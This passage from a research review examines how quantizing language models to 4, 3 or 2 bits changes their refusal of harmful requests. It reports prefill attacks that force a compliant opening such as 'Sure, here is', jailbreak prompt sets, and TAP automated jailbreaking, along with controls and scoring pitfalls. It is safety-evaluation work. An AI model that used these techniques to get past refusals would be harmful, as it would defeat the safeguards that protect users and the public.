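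The formula worked less well for language models acting as judges. For a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, partly because some decisions with large margins also flipped. So decisions near the boundary probably explain much of the churn in chat models, but not necessarily all of it.

Unbiased noise tends to pull compliance rates towards 50%. Suppose a model's margins follow a normal distribution and rounding adds independent noise with half the standard deviation. A compliance rate of 1.6% would rise to about 2.8%, because far more prompts start on the refusing side than on the complying side. A rate of 45% would hardly change. Small rises from a near-zero baseline, which are common in the Banterhearts tables, could therefore occur even if rounding did not favour compliance.

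### Prefill raised harmful continuations in one model

With eight tokens prefilled, the judge labelled 18.0% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, a rise of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Among the prompts whose label changed, 68 drew a harmful reply only at 4 bits and 33 only at 16 bits. Kaya compared these two counts with McNemar's test (p = 0.0019 after correction for multiple tests). When Llama Guard labelled the replies instead, the rise was 11.0 points.

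For Llama and Qwen3-4B, the judge's labels give evidence that any difference is smaller than 5 points, the margin Kaya had fixed in advance. The 90% intervals for both models lie inside that margin.

The study also includes results with no prefill and with a two-token prefill. With no prefill, the prompt is a direct request, so comparing the three rows below shows whether quantization has a larger effect when the opening of the reply is forced. The log-odds column is calculated from the published rates.

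| Tokens prefilled | Qwen2.5-3B, 16 bits | Qwen2.5-3B, 4 bits | Change, points | Change, log-odds | Llama, points | Qwen3-4B, points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.6% | 4.3% | +2.7 | +1.0 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 17.6% | +6.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| 8 | 18.0% | 24.2% | +6.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

Quantization raised harmful compliance by more percentage points under prefill than for direct requests, with a gap of 3.5 points at eight tokens. On the log-odds scale, however, direct requests changed most. The direct-request figure rests on only 19 changed labels, 17 of them towards compliance, so its size is uncertain. Kaya registered a test of whether the shift depends on the number of forced tokens but did not report the result. The table therefore does not clearly support the idea that quantization makes prefill in particular more effective, even in the one model where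 prefill worked better at 4 bits.

When Kaya forced replies to the same requests to begin with the generic "Sure, here is", Qwen2.5-3B's rise was 4.3 points, which was not significant after correction (p = 0.14). The other two models again showed no shift. A strongly compliant opening tailored to the request seems to expose the weakness better than a generic one, though the intervals for the two openings overlap.

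### Why the human labels give a larger rise

By human labels, Qwen2.5-3B's rise was 19.4 points, about three times the judge's figure. The 95% interval is wide, from 6.0 to 33.4, because of how Kaya chose the replies to label.

For each model, Kaya labelled every pair whose two replies the judge had labelled differently. The remaining pairs were too many to read, so Kaya sampled 25 in which the judge had labelled both replies harmful and 25 in which it had labelled both harmless. This gave 400 pairs across the three models. The pairs appeared in random order, with no sign of which build had produced which reply.

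Among the 101 pairs that the judge had split for Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya found 34 in which only the 4-bit reply was harmful and 9 in which only the 16-bit reply was. This is good evidence for the direction of the shift (p = 0.00017), but the surplus of 25 adds only 4.4 points when spread over all 562 prompts. The other 15 points of the 19.4-point human estimate come from the 50 sampled pairs. The judge had called both replies harmless for 393 prompts, and Kaya sampled 25 of those pairs, so each stands for about 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points. Five or six pairs could account for most of the estimate, so it is too imprecise to show the size of the effect.

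The judge probably missed harmful replies. By the weighted human labels, 38.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies were harmful, compared with 21.1% by the judge. Much of the gap seems to come from replies cut short by the 128-token limit. Many of these open with something like a refusal, begin to comply and then stop. The judge tended to label a reply harmful only if the text contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. The two disagreed on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of complete ones, and 85% of this model's 4-bit replies hit the limit.

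The shift persisted with longer replies. When Kaya tripled the reply length limit on a subset of 150 prompts, the judge's estimate of the shift rose from 4.0 to 6.0 points.

Agreement between the judge and the human annotator, measured by kappa, was 0.50 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.60 for Llama and 0.52 for Qwen3-4B. Under the registered plan, a kappa below 0.60 counted as a failure of the judge and required labeling another 100 pairs, which Kaya did not do. The extra labels would have narrowed the interval that most needed it. Kaya was the only annotator, so how often a second annotator would have agreed is unknown. For the other two models, the human estimates were +0.7 and −4.0 points, with intervals too wide to rule out a shift of several points.

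### Llama complied with fewer jailbreak prompts

In the jailbreak test, Llama fulfilled 45.0% of the 400 prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits, a fall of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). The label changed between 16 and 4 bits on 67 prompts, and on 54 of those Llama complied at 16 bits but not at 4. At 8 bits the rate fell by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Noise is unlikely to explain the 4-bit fall, because it pulls a rate towards 50% and this rate moved further away.

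Kaya had noticed the effect in an earlier set of 200 prompts and kept the 400 to confirm it. The table shows why a separate confirmation set was necessary.

| Model | First 200 jailbreak prompts | 400 held-out jailbreak prompts | Prefill test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +5.0 | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −14.5 | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.0 | +3.8 | −1.6 |

On the first 200 prompts, Qwen3-4B's 10-point rise looked as convincing as Llama's fall, but on new prompts it shrank to 3.8 points and was not significant after correction. Each number in the four-family experiment is based on 30 prompts, so effects of this size could appear there and then disappear on new prompts.

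Llama's fall also appeared when Llama Guard labeled the replies (7.2 points) and when the replies were three times as long (10.7 points). On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Llama complied 5.0 points less at 4 bits, while Qwen2.5-3B complied 3.2 points more and Qwen3-4B 3.8 points more. The intervals for both Qwen models exclude zero, so Qwen3-4B's null result in the two main tests does not show that 4-bit rounding has no effect on its refusals.

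SORRY-Bench includes linguistic rewrites of its requests, so Kaya could check for amplification by comparing the effect of 4-bit quantization on the rewrites with its effect on the original wording. The difference was +2.9 points for Qwen2.5-3B, +1.0 for Llama and −1.5 for Qwen3-4B, all compatible with zero. But the intervals extend at least 4 points from zero, and nearly 8 for Llama, so the comparison could have missed a modest amplification.

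The prefill and jailbreak tests use different requests, so the contrast between them could come from the prompts rather than from whether the model writes its own opening. To check, Kaya reran the 400 jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is" already in the assistant's turn. Llama's shift almost disappeared, shrinking to −1.3 points. On these prompts, the 4-bit build was more cautious only when it wrote its own first words, which fits the view that refusal depends mostly on the opening tokens. The forced opening also raised Llama's compliance at 16 bits, so the two conditions are not perfectly comparable.

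The same check was inconclusive for Qwen2.5-3B, which fell by 3.3 points with the generic opening, a change small enough to be due to chance. Its rise in the prefill test may depend on a more compliant opening, plainer requests, or both.

### The 4-bit build of Llama was not better at spotting harm

To test whether Llama's lower compliance rate on jailbreaks meant it had become safer, Kaya gave each model 250 harmless XSTest requests with dangerous-sounding words and 210 harmless WildJailbreak requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The table gives the change in refusal at 4 bits.

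| Model | Plain harmless requests | Harmless requests in jailbreak style |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.2 | −8.6 |

Llama refused plain requests about as often at 4 bits as at 16 bits, but its refusal rate on jailbreak-styled requests rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. The 4-bit build seems more likely to refuse prompts in that style, whether or not the request is harmful. Qwen3-4B instead refused fewer harmless jailbreak-styled prompts at 4 bits and complied with slightly more harmful ones.

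In Llama, rounding strengthened the reaction to the jailbreak wrapper. This counts against the suggestion that models learn to recognise familiar wrappers and that rounding might erase this learned defence. The evidence is only suggestive, because Kaya did not register the comparison in advance and the Llama result (p = 0.017) is not corrected for multiple tests.

### Mirrored, shuffled and random errors

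Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes its weights, and perhaps any change of that size would make Llama more cautious and Qwen2.5-3B more compliant. Kaya tested this by building models with artificial errors in their weights.

For each weight matrix W, let E be the rounding error, the quantized weights minus the originals. The real build uses W + E. The mirror build uses W − E, so every error keeps its size but changes its sign. Three shuffled builds move the errors to different weights within each group of 64. Three Gaussian builds replace the errors with random noise, scaled to keep the total error in each row the same. Two more builds use half and twice the real error, respectively.

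All of these run at 16 bits, so Kaya checked the method by also adding the real error to the 16-bit weights. On the first 150 prompts, this copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.7 for the real build, so the check seemed to have failed. On all 562 prompts, it shifted by 4.8 points, close to the real build's 6.2.

| Change to the 16-bit weights | Qwen2.5-3B, prefill test | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak test |
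|---|---:|---:|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Under Kaya's decision rule, a shift counts as the model's general lean if the six random builds together clearly move in the same direction as the real one and the mirror does not reverse the shift. It counts as specific to the rounding error if the mirror clearly reverses it, or if the random builds average close to zero and the real build clearly differs from them. Both shifts met this last condition. The random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, and the real builds differed from those averages by 5.8 and 9.1 points.

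Llama's six random builds vary widely, which the averages do not show. Three shifted by 6 points or more, two down and one up, and each of those intervals excludes zero. Random damage of this size can therefore change Llama's refusals appreciably, though not in a consistent direction. The real build lies outside the range of all six, but six draws are too few to show how unusual it is. The rule establishes that the sign of the shift is specific to the real build's particular error pattern, but not whether rounding to a grid produces more harmful patterns than chance would.

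The shuffled builds of Llama averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while the Gaussian builds averaged +2.5. Shuffling keeps the same error values in each group, so some of Llama's shift may come from those values rather than from their positions, but three builds of each kind are too few to tell.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, used the same kinds of control on a harmless behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a model told to like pandas, which gave it a hidden preference for pandas. At 16 bits it named the panda as its favourite animal with a probability of 53–56%, compared with about 17% for control models. Two 4-bit quantizers, HQQ and NF4, produced errors of nearly the same size, but HQQ raised the probability to 61–67% and NF4 lowered it to 28–30%. When they shuffled HQQ's errors within groups, the strength of the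 preference relative to the controls ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original value.

This independent result supports Kaya's finding that the size of the error does not determine its effect on behaviour. It is less clear how far this applies to refusal. When Masud and Shefa taught the preference openly, with text that mentioned pandas, the same rearrangements kept it between 0.64 and 1.19 times its original value. Safety training also teaches refusal openly, so refusal may resemble this more stable case. But the weights of the openly trained models had also changed less, and Masud and Shefa could not tell whether the stability came from that or from the training method.

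### The dose of an error is not the number of bits

The half-size, real, double and mirrored builds have weights W + aE, where W is the original weights, E is the quantization error, and a is ½, 1, 2 or −1 respectively. Behaviour changed almost in proportion to a. Kaya fitted slopes of +4.6 points per unit of a for Qwen2.5-3B (95% interval 3.3 to 5.9) and −7.2 for Llama (95% interval −8.8 to −5.6).

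The mirror build makes it possible to split a shift into two parts. Near the original weights, the shift can be approximated as

shift(a) ≈ αa + βa².

Only the first term changes sign with the error, so α is half the difference between the real and mirror shifts, and β is half their sum. For Llama, α = (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 and β = (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3. About a third of Llama's fall at 4 bits would therefore occur whichever sign the error had, though the interval for β just reaches zero. For Qwen2.5-3B, α is 4.6 and β is 1.6.

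These slopes show how the response changes with the size of one fixed error pattern. They can't be converted into a slope per bit, because each reduction in precision creates a new pattern instead of enlarging the old one. In the block of six weights from the first section, the 4-bit errors on the four middle weights were +0.02, −0.04, −0.01 and +0.04. Doubling them gives +0.04, −0.08, −0.02 and +0.08, but rounding the same weights to 3 bits gives about +0.05, +0.003, −0.05 and +0.03. The second error is now positive and close to zero, and the third is five times its 4-bit size.

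If behaviour depends on the pattern of quantization errors, neighbouring quantization levels can change compliance in opposite directions, even when the response to each pattern is smooth. That could help explain irregular series such as Llama 3B's roleplay results in the four-family experiment, although nobody has tested those builds this way. At 2 bits the errors are much larger, so the linear approximation may fail and general damage may matter more than the pattern.

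The half-size error in Llama lowered compliance by 5.8 points (p = 0.0022) but raised the average loss on reference text by only 0.005 nats per token. That is equivalent to a 0.5% rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and most quality checks would miss a change that small. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, reports a similar result for quantization of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Cache quantization does not change the weights, so this is a parallel case rather than a replication.

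### Other builds at about four bits

Kaya then tried other quantizers on the two combinations of model and test that had shown a shift.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, prefill test | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| mlx-lm default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | failed build | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

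MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format with unevenly spaced grid points. It had the largest effect on Llama and none on Qwen2.5-3B's prefilled replies, although it damaged text prediction in both models more than any other working 4-bit build. In 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, the MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its turn and invented the user's next message.

Q4_K_M didn't significantly change the rate of harmful continuations in either model. It did change the labels of 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 11.5% of Llama's, but these changes largely offset each other. Its slightly higher bit count doesn't explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B, because an mlx-lm build with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and raised harmful continuations by 4.1 points. A mixed build at 4.77 bits per weight raised them by 8.0 points. Kaya ran Q4_K_M in llama.cpp and compared it with a 16-bit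 copy in the same program, which removes the software mismatch that affected the earlier comparison of formats.

In this study, AWQ made no significant difference to Llama's compliance, and GPTQ reduced it. These results conflict with Kadadekar's, in which the refusal rates of AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model fell by more than 20 points. The two studies used different software to make the builds and different prompts to test them, so the name of a quantization method is not enough to predict its effect on safety, even for one model.

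In the failed GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B, loss on reference text rose by 9.3 nats per token, compared with 0.08 for AWQ. Keeping some layers at 6 bits did not repair the build, and Kaya excluded it. An audit that didn't check this loss could have reported the build's output as the effect of GPTQ on refusal.

Similarity between error patterns does not predict the results either. Kaya measured the cosine similarity between each quantizer's error and that of the default build. For Llama, the similarity was 0.32 with GPTQ and 0.07 with MXFP4. If only the part of the error that matches the default pattern affected behaviour, GPTQ should lower compliance by about 3 points and MXFP4 by less than 1. Compliance fell by 5.2 points with GPTQ, which is compatible with that prediction, but by 16 with MXFP4, which is not. There must be many error patterns that lower Llama's compliance, and the default build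 happened to contain one of them.

### Movement along the refusal direction

Finally, Kaya looked for the shift inside the models. Earlier probes had compared only which way the refusal direction points, but Kaya measured how far each prompt moves the activations along that direction just before the reply continues. Under the single-direction account, this value should be lower in builds that comply more.

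In the prefill test, the value was 0.80 lower in the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B than in the original, and slightly higher in the mirror build. The drop grew from 0.36 at half the error to 2.16 at twice the error. But a Gaussian build and the MXFP4 build also lowered the value, by 0.66 and 0.61, with no rise in harmful continuations. On the jailbreak prompts, where Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour did not shift, the 4-bit build lowered the value further, by 1.42. Across 15 builds, the correlation with compliance was −0.44, which is not significant (p = 0.10).

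Llama's results are no clearer. In the jailbreak test, the value was 0.13 higher for the 4-bit build than for the original, as the account predicts. But it rose by nearly as much in the prefill test, where compliance did not change. The build with twice the error complied least but had a lower value than the original. Across 14 builds, the correlation was −0.54 (p = 0.047).

Quantization therefore moves activations along the refusal direction, but the movement does not show whether a given build will refuse more or less. The same build moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations in the same direction in both tests but changed the outcome in only one, which weakens the prediction that a common shift should affect all families of prompts alike.

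One reason may be that a single direction does not capture every kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares directions computed from different sets of prompts. A direction based on refusals of harmful requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with a reference direction of the same kind, compared with only 0.39 for a direction based on refusals of harmless requests. The extra refusals in Llama's 4-bit build included refusals of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so a probe built around harmful requests could miss part of the change.

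## Small models at very low precision: harmful compliance or incoherent text

Most of Kaya's 4-bit models still wrote fluent replies, so a judge could decide whether each reply helped. A smaller model, or the same model at 2 or 3 bits, may repeat one phrase or produce text that doesn't answer the prompt. Because such a reply contains no refusal, many scoring rules count it as harmful compliance, which raises the measured compliance rate even though the user gets nothing usable.

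### Broken builds that still produce text

Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, looked for non-working builds among 305 in the official library of Ollama, the program Banterhearts used. Builds flagged by a 15-task coding screen then attempted all 164 problems in HumanEval+, a Python benchmark. Seven solved six problems or fewer. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most 4 billion weights, and made up 15% of the 48 such builds. Patodiya defined this group after seeing the results, but found no such failure among the other 257 builds.

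The failed builds produced text at normal speed without crashing or refusing, so a check for refusal phrases would probably count much of that text as compliance.

Two of the seven are builds of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them at Q3_K_S, the level at which the keyword-scored DAN-style series for Llama 1B began to rise. This match is a reason to check whether the replies in that series make sense, but it does not show that they were garbled. Banterhearts may not have used the library's files, and a build that can't write code may still be able to write a refusal.

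Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights and got identical tensors, so those five were not corrupted. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding an importance matrix raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 problems at three of the four failing quantization levels. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B worked without one. Model size and bits per weight therefore do not alone determine whether a build collapses, and a jump in measured compliance at Q2_K might disappear if someone rebuilt the model in the same format with an importance matrix.

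### A third label for unusable replies

*Conclusive Report 134-137* counts any reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, so incoherent roleplay replies should usually have scored as successful jailbreaks. This complicates the lost-persona explanation for roleplay's shallow slope. A judge that checks only for harmful content makes the opposite error and rates a model that can no longer write a sentence as perfectly safe.

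*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) avoids both errors by sorting replies into safe, unsafe and invalid. The table shows some of its results on the English part of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts. SmoothQuant usually quantizes activations as well as weights.

| Build | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B, full precision | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
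| Gemma 7B, SmoothQuant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full precision | 83.3% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AWQ | 80.6% | 17.5% | 1.6% |

If every reply that is not safe counted as compliance, the SmoothQuant build of Gemma would have a rate of about 100%. If only unsafe replies counted, its rate would be zero. For Llama under AWQ, the safe share fell by 2.6 points, but only about half of that went to unsafe replies and the rest became invalid. (The safe and unsafe shares have standard deviations of about 3 points, so the whole change may be noise.)

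Kaya's judge also had a label for incoherent replies, which did not count as harmful. For Phi-2 under GPTQ, Banterhearts reports only refusal rates, one based on keywords and one on a judge, and neither shows how many of the remaining replies were usable.

### Qwen3-1.7B at four bits

The clearest case of this confusion is in *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), which tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. It compared the original 16-bit format (BF16) with INT8, AWQ and a 4-bit integer format (INT4). Each prompt included five examples, because replies from the 4B model were less coherent without them. The paper does not describe the examples, which could themselves affect refusal. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request.

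The 1.7B model fulfilled 56.67% of 450 SORRY-Bench requests at BF16 and 77.56% at INT4. That increase of 94 requests is far too large to attribute to chance. But the share of replies that Agnihotri and colleagues classed as incoherent because of repetition also rose, from 3.11% to 42%.

The paper does not give the number of replies that were both repetitive and labelled as fulfilling the request. The published rates still set limits on it. Let N be the number of replies, F the number labelled fulfilled, R the number classed as repetitive, and x the number in both groups. Then

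F + R − N ≤ x ≤ min(F, R),

and the number of coherent replies that fulfilled the request is F − x. At INT4, F is 349 and R is 189. Only 101 replies were not labelled fulfilled, so at least 88 of the 189 repetitive ones must have been. Coherent fulfilment therefore lies between 160 and 261 replies. The same calculation for every format gives these ranges:

| Format | Fulfilled | Repetitive | Fulfilled and coherent |
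|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BF16 | 255 (56.7%) | 14 (3.1%) | 53.6–56.7% |
| INT8 | 269 (59.8%) | 17 (3.8%) | 56.0–59.8% |
| AWQ | 271 (60.2%) | 34 (7.6%) | 52.7–60.2% |
| INT4 | 349 (77.6%) | 189 (42.0%) | 35.6–58.0% |

The INT4 and BF16 ranges overlap. Coherent fulfilment could have fallen by as much as 21 points or risen by at most 4.4 points (20 replies). A rise of that size could easily be due to chance. At least 74 of the 94 extra fulfilments were repetitive text.

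The AWQ result also shows that bit-width alone did not cause the collapse. AWQ normally stores weights at 4 bits too, but only 7.6% of the AWQ model's replies were repetitive.

### Fewer refusals, but perhaps fewer usable answers

These limits apply to coherent fulfilment as a share of all requests, which is the rate that matters to someone seeking harmful help. The number of coherent replies, 261 at INT4, is a better denominator for measuring whether the model became less likely to refuse. The next table shows how both rates depend on how the judge treated repetitive text.

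| Repetitive INT4 replies labelled fulfilled | Coherent fulfilment, share of all requests | Coherent fulfilment, share of coherent replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 189 | 35.6% | 61.3% |
| 147, the same rate as for all replies | 44.9% | 77.4% |
| 88, the minimum | 58.0% | 100% |
| BF16, for comparison | 53.6–56.7% | 55.3–58.5% |

In the middle case, the model refuses in a much smaller share of its coherent replies than it does at BF16, yet it gives fewer coherent harmful answers in total. The bottom INT4 row is hard to believe because it implies that the model never wrote a coherent refusal.

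Weaker refusal explains little of the increase over BF16 in the top row. If 58% of replies stayed coherent and fulfilled requests at the BF16 rate of 56.7%, and the judge counted all the repetitive text as fulfilment, the measured rate would be 0.58 × 56.7 + 42 = 74.9%. The observed rate was 77.6%, or 12 more replies.

Even in the top row, fulfilment among coherent replies is only about 3 points above the highest BF16 figure. This small excess could be due to chance or selection. If the requests the model tends to refuse were also the most likely to make it loop, the remaining coherent replies would show more compliance even if its tendency to refuse had not changed.

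### What a count of repeated phrases misses

To find incoherent replies, Agnihotri and colleagues split each one into overlapping sequences of three words, called 3-grams, and calculated

R = (N_total − N_unique) / N_total,

where R is now the repetition ratio. They classed a reply as incoherent if R exceeded 30%. Suppose a reply consists of a six-word sentence written three times, and the six words are all different. Its 18 words contain 16 overlapping 3-grams, only six of them unique, so R is 10/16, or 62.5%.

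Normal text rarely reaches the threshold of 30% repeated 3-grams. A long list of 15-word items that all open with the same five words reaches only about 20%. Song lyrics or code could exceed 30%, but the 3% rate at BF16 suggests that false alarms are uncommon.

The measure misses nonsense that does not repeat. A reply could be a string of unrelated words, drift to another topic or break off after a few words, and still pass. If the INT4 build produced many such replies, its rate of usable harmful answers would be lower than the ranges above.

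Using R to identify incoherent replies can also misclassify harmful answers. A 200-word harmful answer followed by 200 words of a repeated ten-word sentence has an R of about 47%, so it counts as incoherent even though the user received the answer. The upper limit of 58% therefore applies only to non-repetitive fulfilment of harmful requests. Someone would have to read the 189 replies to find out how many contained such an answer. The one INT4 reply that the paper prints, to a request for an insult, repeats forms of the word "insinuate" and contains neither an insult nor a clear refusal.

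The model's other scores also suggest a general collapse. At INT4, its score fell from 41.5% to 9.2% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and from 42.6% to 23.2% on the exam questions in MMLU-Pro. It had to generate text for both. On tests where the software only compared the probabilities of fixed answers, scores fell by about 5 points at most, and the TruthfulQA score rose by 3. A model cannot start looping when it isn't generating text, so someone who checked this build only with fixed-answer tests could have missed the problem.

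### The smaller rise in Qwen3-4B

Agnihotri and colleagues found little sign of a similar collapse in the 4B model. At INT4 it followed 82.3% of InFoBench instructions, compared with 83.3% at BF16, although its success rate on everyday user requests fell by 8.3 points. Its SORRY-Bench fulfilment rate rose from 14.67% to 19.00%.

The number of fulfilled requests rose from 44 to 57 out of 300. A test that treats the two sets of replies as independent gives p = 0.16, with a 95% interval for the change of about −1.6 to +10.3 percentage points. Agnihotri and colleagues report no intervals and acknowledge that this makes close results hard to distinguish from noise.

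A paired test would suit the design better because both builds answered the same requests, but it requires the number of labels that changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. A net change of 13 would reach p < 0.05 in McNemar's test only if no more than 37 of the 300 labels changed. At the rates of change in Kaya's 4-bit prefill test, 24 to 56 labels would have changed, so the rise may or may not be statistically significant.

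Two other results point in the same direction. Agnihotri and colleagues tested 426 SORRY-Bench requests, using a judge made for that benchmark, and measured fulfilment of 35.9% at BF16 and 44.1% at INT4 (p = 0.014 if the replies are treated as independent). Kaya's 4-bit build of a closely related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, complied 3.8 percentage points more often on the held-out jailbreak prompts, but the rise was not significant after correction.

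The choice of judge affects the measured compliance rate. The two BF16 rates from *Jagged Robustness* differ by 21 points, although the prompts may have differed too. On the 426 plain requests, rates from a keyword rule were within about 2 points of the model judge's. In a separate test with an optimised suffix, however, the INT4 build's compliance was 80% by the keyword rule and 46% by the model judge, because many replies sounded agreeable but supplied no harmful content.

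### When a model loses the chat format

A model can also write fluent text but stop following the chat template. It may run past the end of its turn and write the user's next message, or continue the whole conversation as if it were a document. Prefilling the assistant turn itself should be especially effective against such a model, because it will tend to continue a compliant opening. The output would be harmful, but the cause might be the failure to follow the template rather than a weaker tendency to refuse.

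June Young Park, Seongwan Kim and Jaeho Lee (2026) address this problem in *Quantization Breaks the Format*. According to Kaya, they wrote compliant prefixes into the assistant turn of GGUF builds and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. That agrees with the contrast between the two Qwen3 models and with Patodiya's seven broken builds, but it does not by itself identify the cause. Small models could be losing the chat format, their safety training or general coherence.

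Testing the builds on harmless requests would help to separate these causes. A build that often fails to end its turn after a harmless request has lost part of the format. If a build ends its turns normally and answers harmless requests sensibly, but continues more harmful prefills than the 16-bit model, weaker refusal is the more likely explanation.

Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B sometimes failed to end its turn after harmless prompts, but it continued harmful prefills no more often than the original. Quantization can therefore impair a model's text generation without increasing harmful compliance. At 2 bits, where the damage is greater, incoherent text and harmful compliance may be harder to separate.

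Some formatting faults are unrelated to precision. Patodiya found that all 12 library builds of deepseek-coder-1.3B, including the 16-bit one, solved at most 6 of the 15 screening tasks. Their files lack the setting that specifies how to split text into tokens, so the software uses a generic rule that changes 6 to 8% of the prompt's tokens. Fourteen other builds also lack the setting but work, so the cause remains uncertain. Someone who tested only the 2-bit build could have blamed quantization for a fault also present at 16 bits.

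## Audits across many models, quantizers and sampling settings

Most of the experiments described so far tested between two and six models, and their results often changed from one model or quantizer to the next. Broader audits can show whether a trend holds across models and quantizers. Their results at 4 bits are mixed, and the largest safety losses appear at 2 bits or in builds whose makers also fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples). The audits therefore do not show safety falling steadily as precision decreases. Their main results do not separate prefix injection, DAN-style prompts and roleplay, so they can be used to test the general trend but not to rank prompt families.

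### Early audits and the break at 2 bits

Hong and colleagues (2024) ran a general trustworthiness benchmark on compressed models in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, they found that quantization was generally safer than pruning, which removes weights, and that quantizing Llama 2 models to 4 bits or more preserved or improved their fairness scores. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that 4-bit quantization can preserve or improve trustworthiness. Neither summary gives a result for jailbreak prompts.

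*Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested jailbreaks on 50 harmful goals from AdvBench, using an automated method called tree of attacks with pruning (TAP). GPT-4o writes a prompt, sends it to the target model, judges the reply and rewrites the prompt until the attack succeeds or the attempts run out. The table gives the share of goals for which the attack succeeded.

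| Model | Original | 8-bit GGUF | 4-bit GGUF | 2-bit GGUF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that moderate quantization improved resistance to jailbreaks, but this holds only for the two Llama 3 models, not for Llama 2. Rounding errors are also tiny at 8 bits, so they are unlikely to explain a 26-point fall there. The original models were not GGUF files, so the software or chat format may have changed along with the precision, as in Kadadekar's comparison of quantizers.

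Comparing only the GGUF builds avoids that problem. Between 8 and 4 bits, the rate changed by +4, +6 and −10 points, all within chance for 50 goals. Between 4 and 2 bits, it rose by 44, 46 and 40 points. Llama 1B's DAN-style series also showed little change followed by a steep rise, but these models are larger and the scoring method is different. Kumar and colleagues do not separate garbled replies from usable ones, so some of the rise at 2 bits could be incoherent text that GPT-4o scored as a success.

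TAP writes new prompts for each build and can use any wording that works, including personas and fiction. The rates therefore measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds, not how a build responds to a fixed prompt. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* reports that Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found quantized models more robust to transfer attacks, which are prepared on another model, but more vulnerable to direct attacks, which are prepared on the target itself. If this finding holds generally, an audit that reuses prompts tuned on the 16-bit original could underestimate the risk from someone who tunes prompts on the quantized copy.

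### Sixty-six variants and no safest method

Later audits tested more quantizers and included some human labels. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks. Four of the six quantization methods were applied to finished models. The other two, STE and QLoRA, continue training while accounting for low precision, and they produced less safe models.

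No quantization method was consistently safest across benchmarks, precisions and models. AWQ and QUIK did well only at 4 bits, and AQLM and Q-PET only at 2 bits, the precisions they were designed for. Comparing AWQ at 4 bits with AQLM at 2 bits would therefore not isolate the effect of removing two bits.

Kharinaev and colleagues wrote 1,067 safety questions and published human labels for 4,268 answers. That is four answers per question, so the labels cover four of the 66 variants, and the results for most variants depend on automatic scoring. The study compares quantization methods but does not compare jailbreak families.

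Nearly all of this work tested models in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* also covers Korean and Arabic and reports larger safety losses in those languages than in English, so an English-only audit could miss part of the loss.

### Fine-tuning can do more damage than rounding

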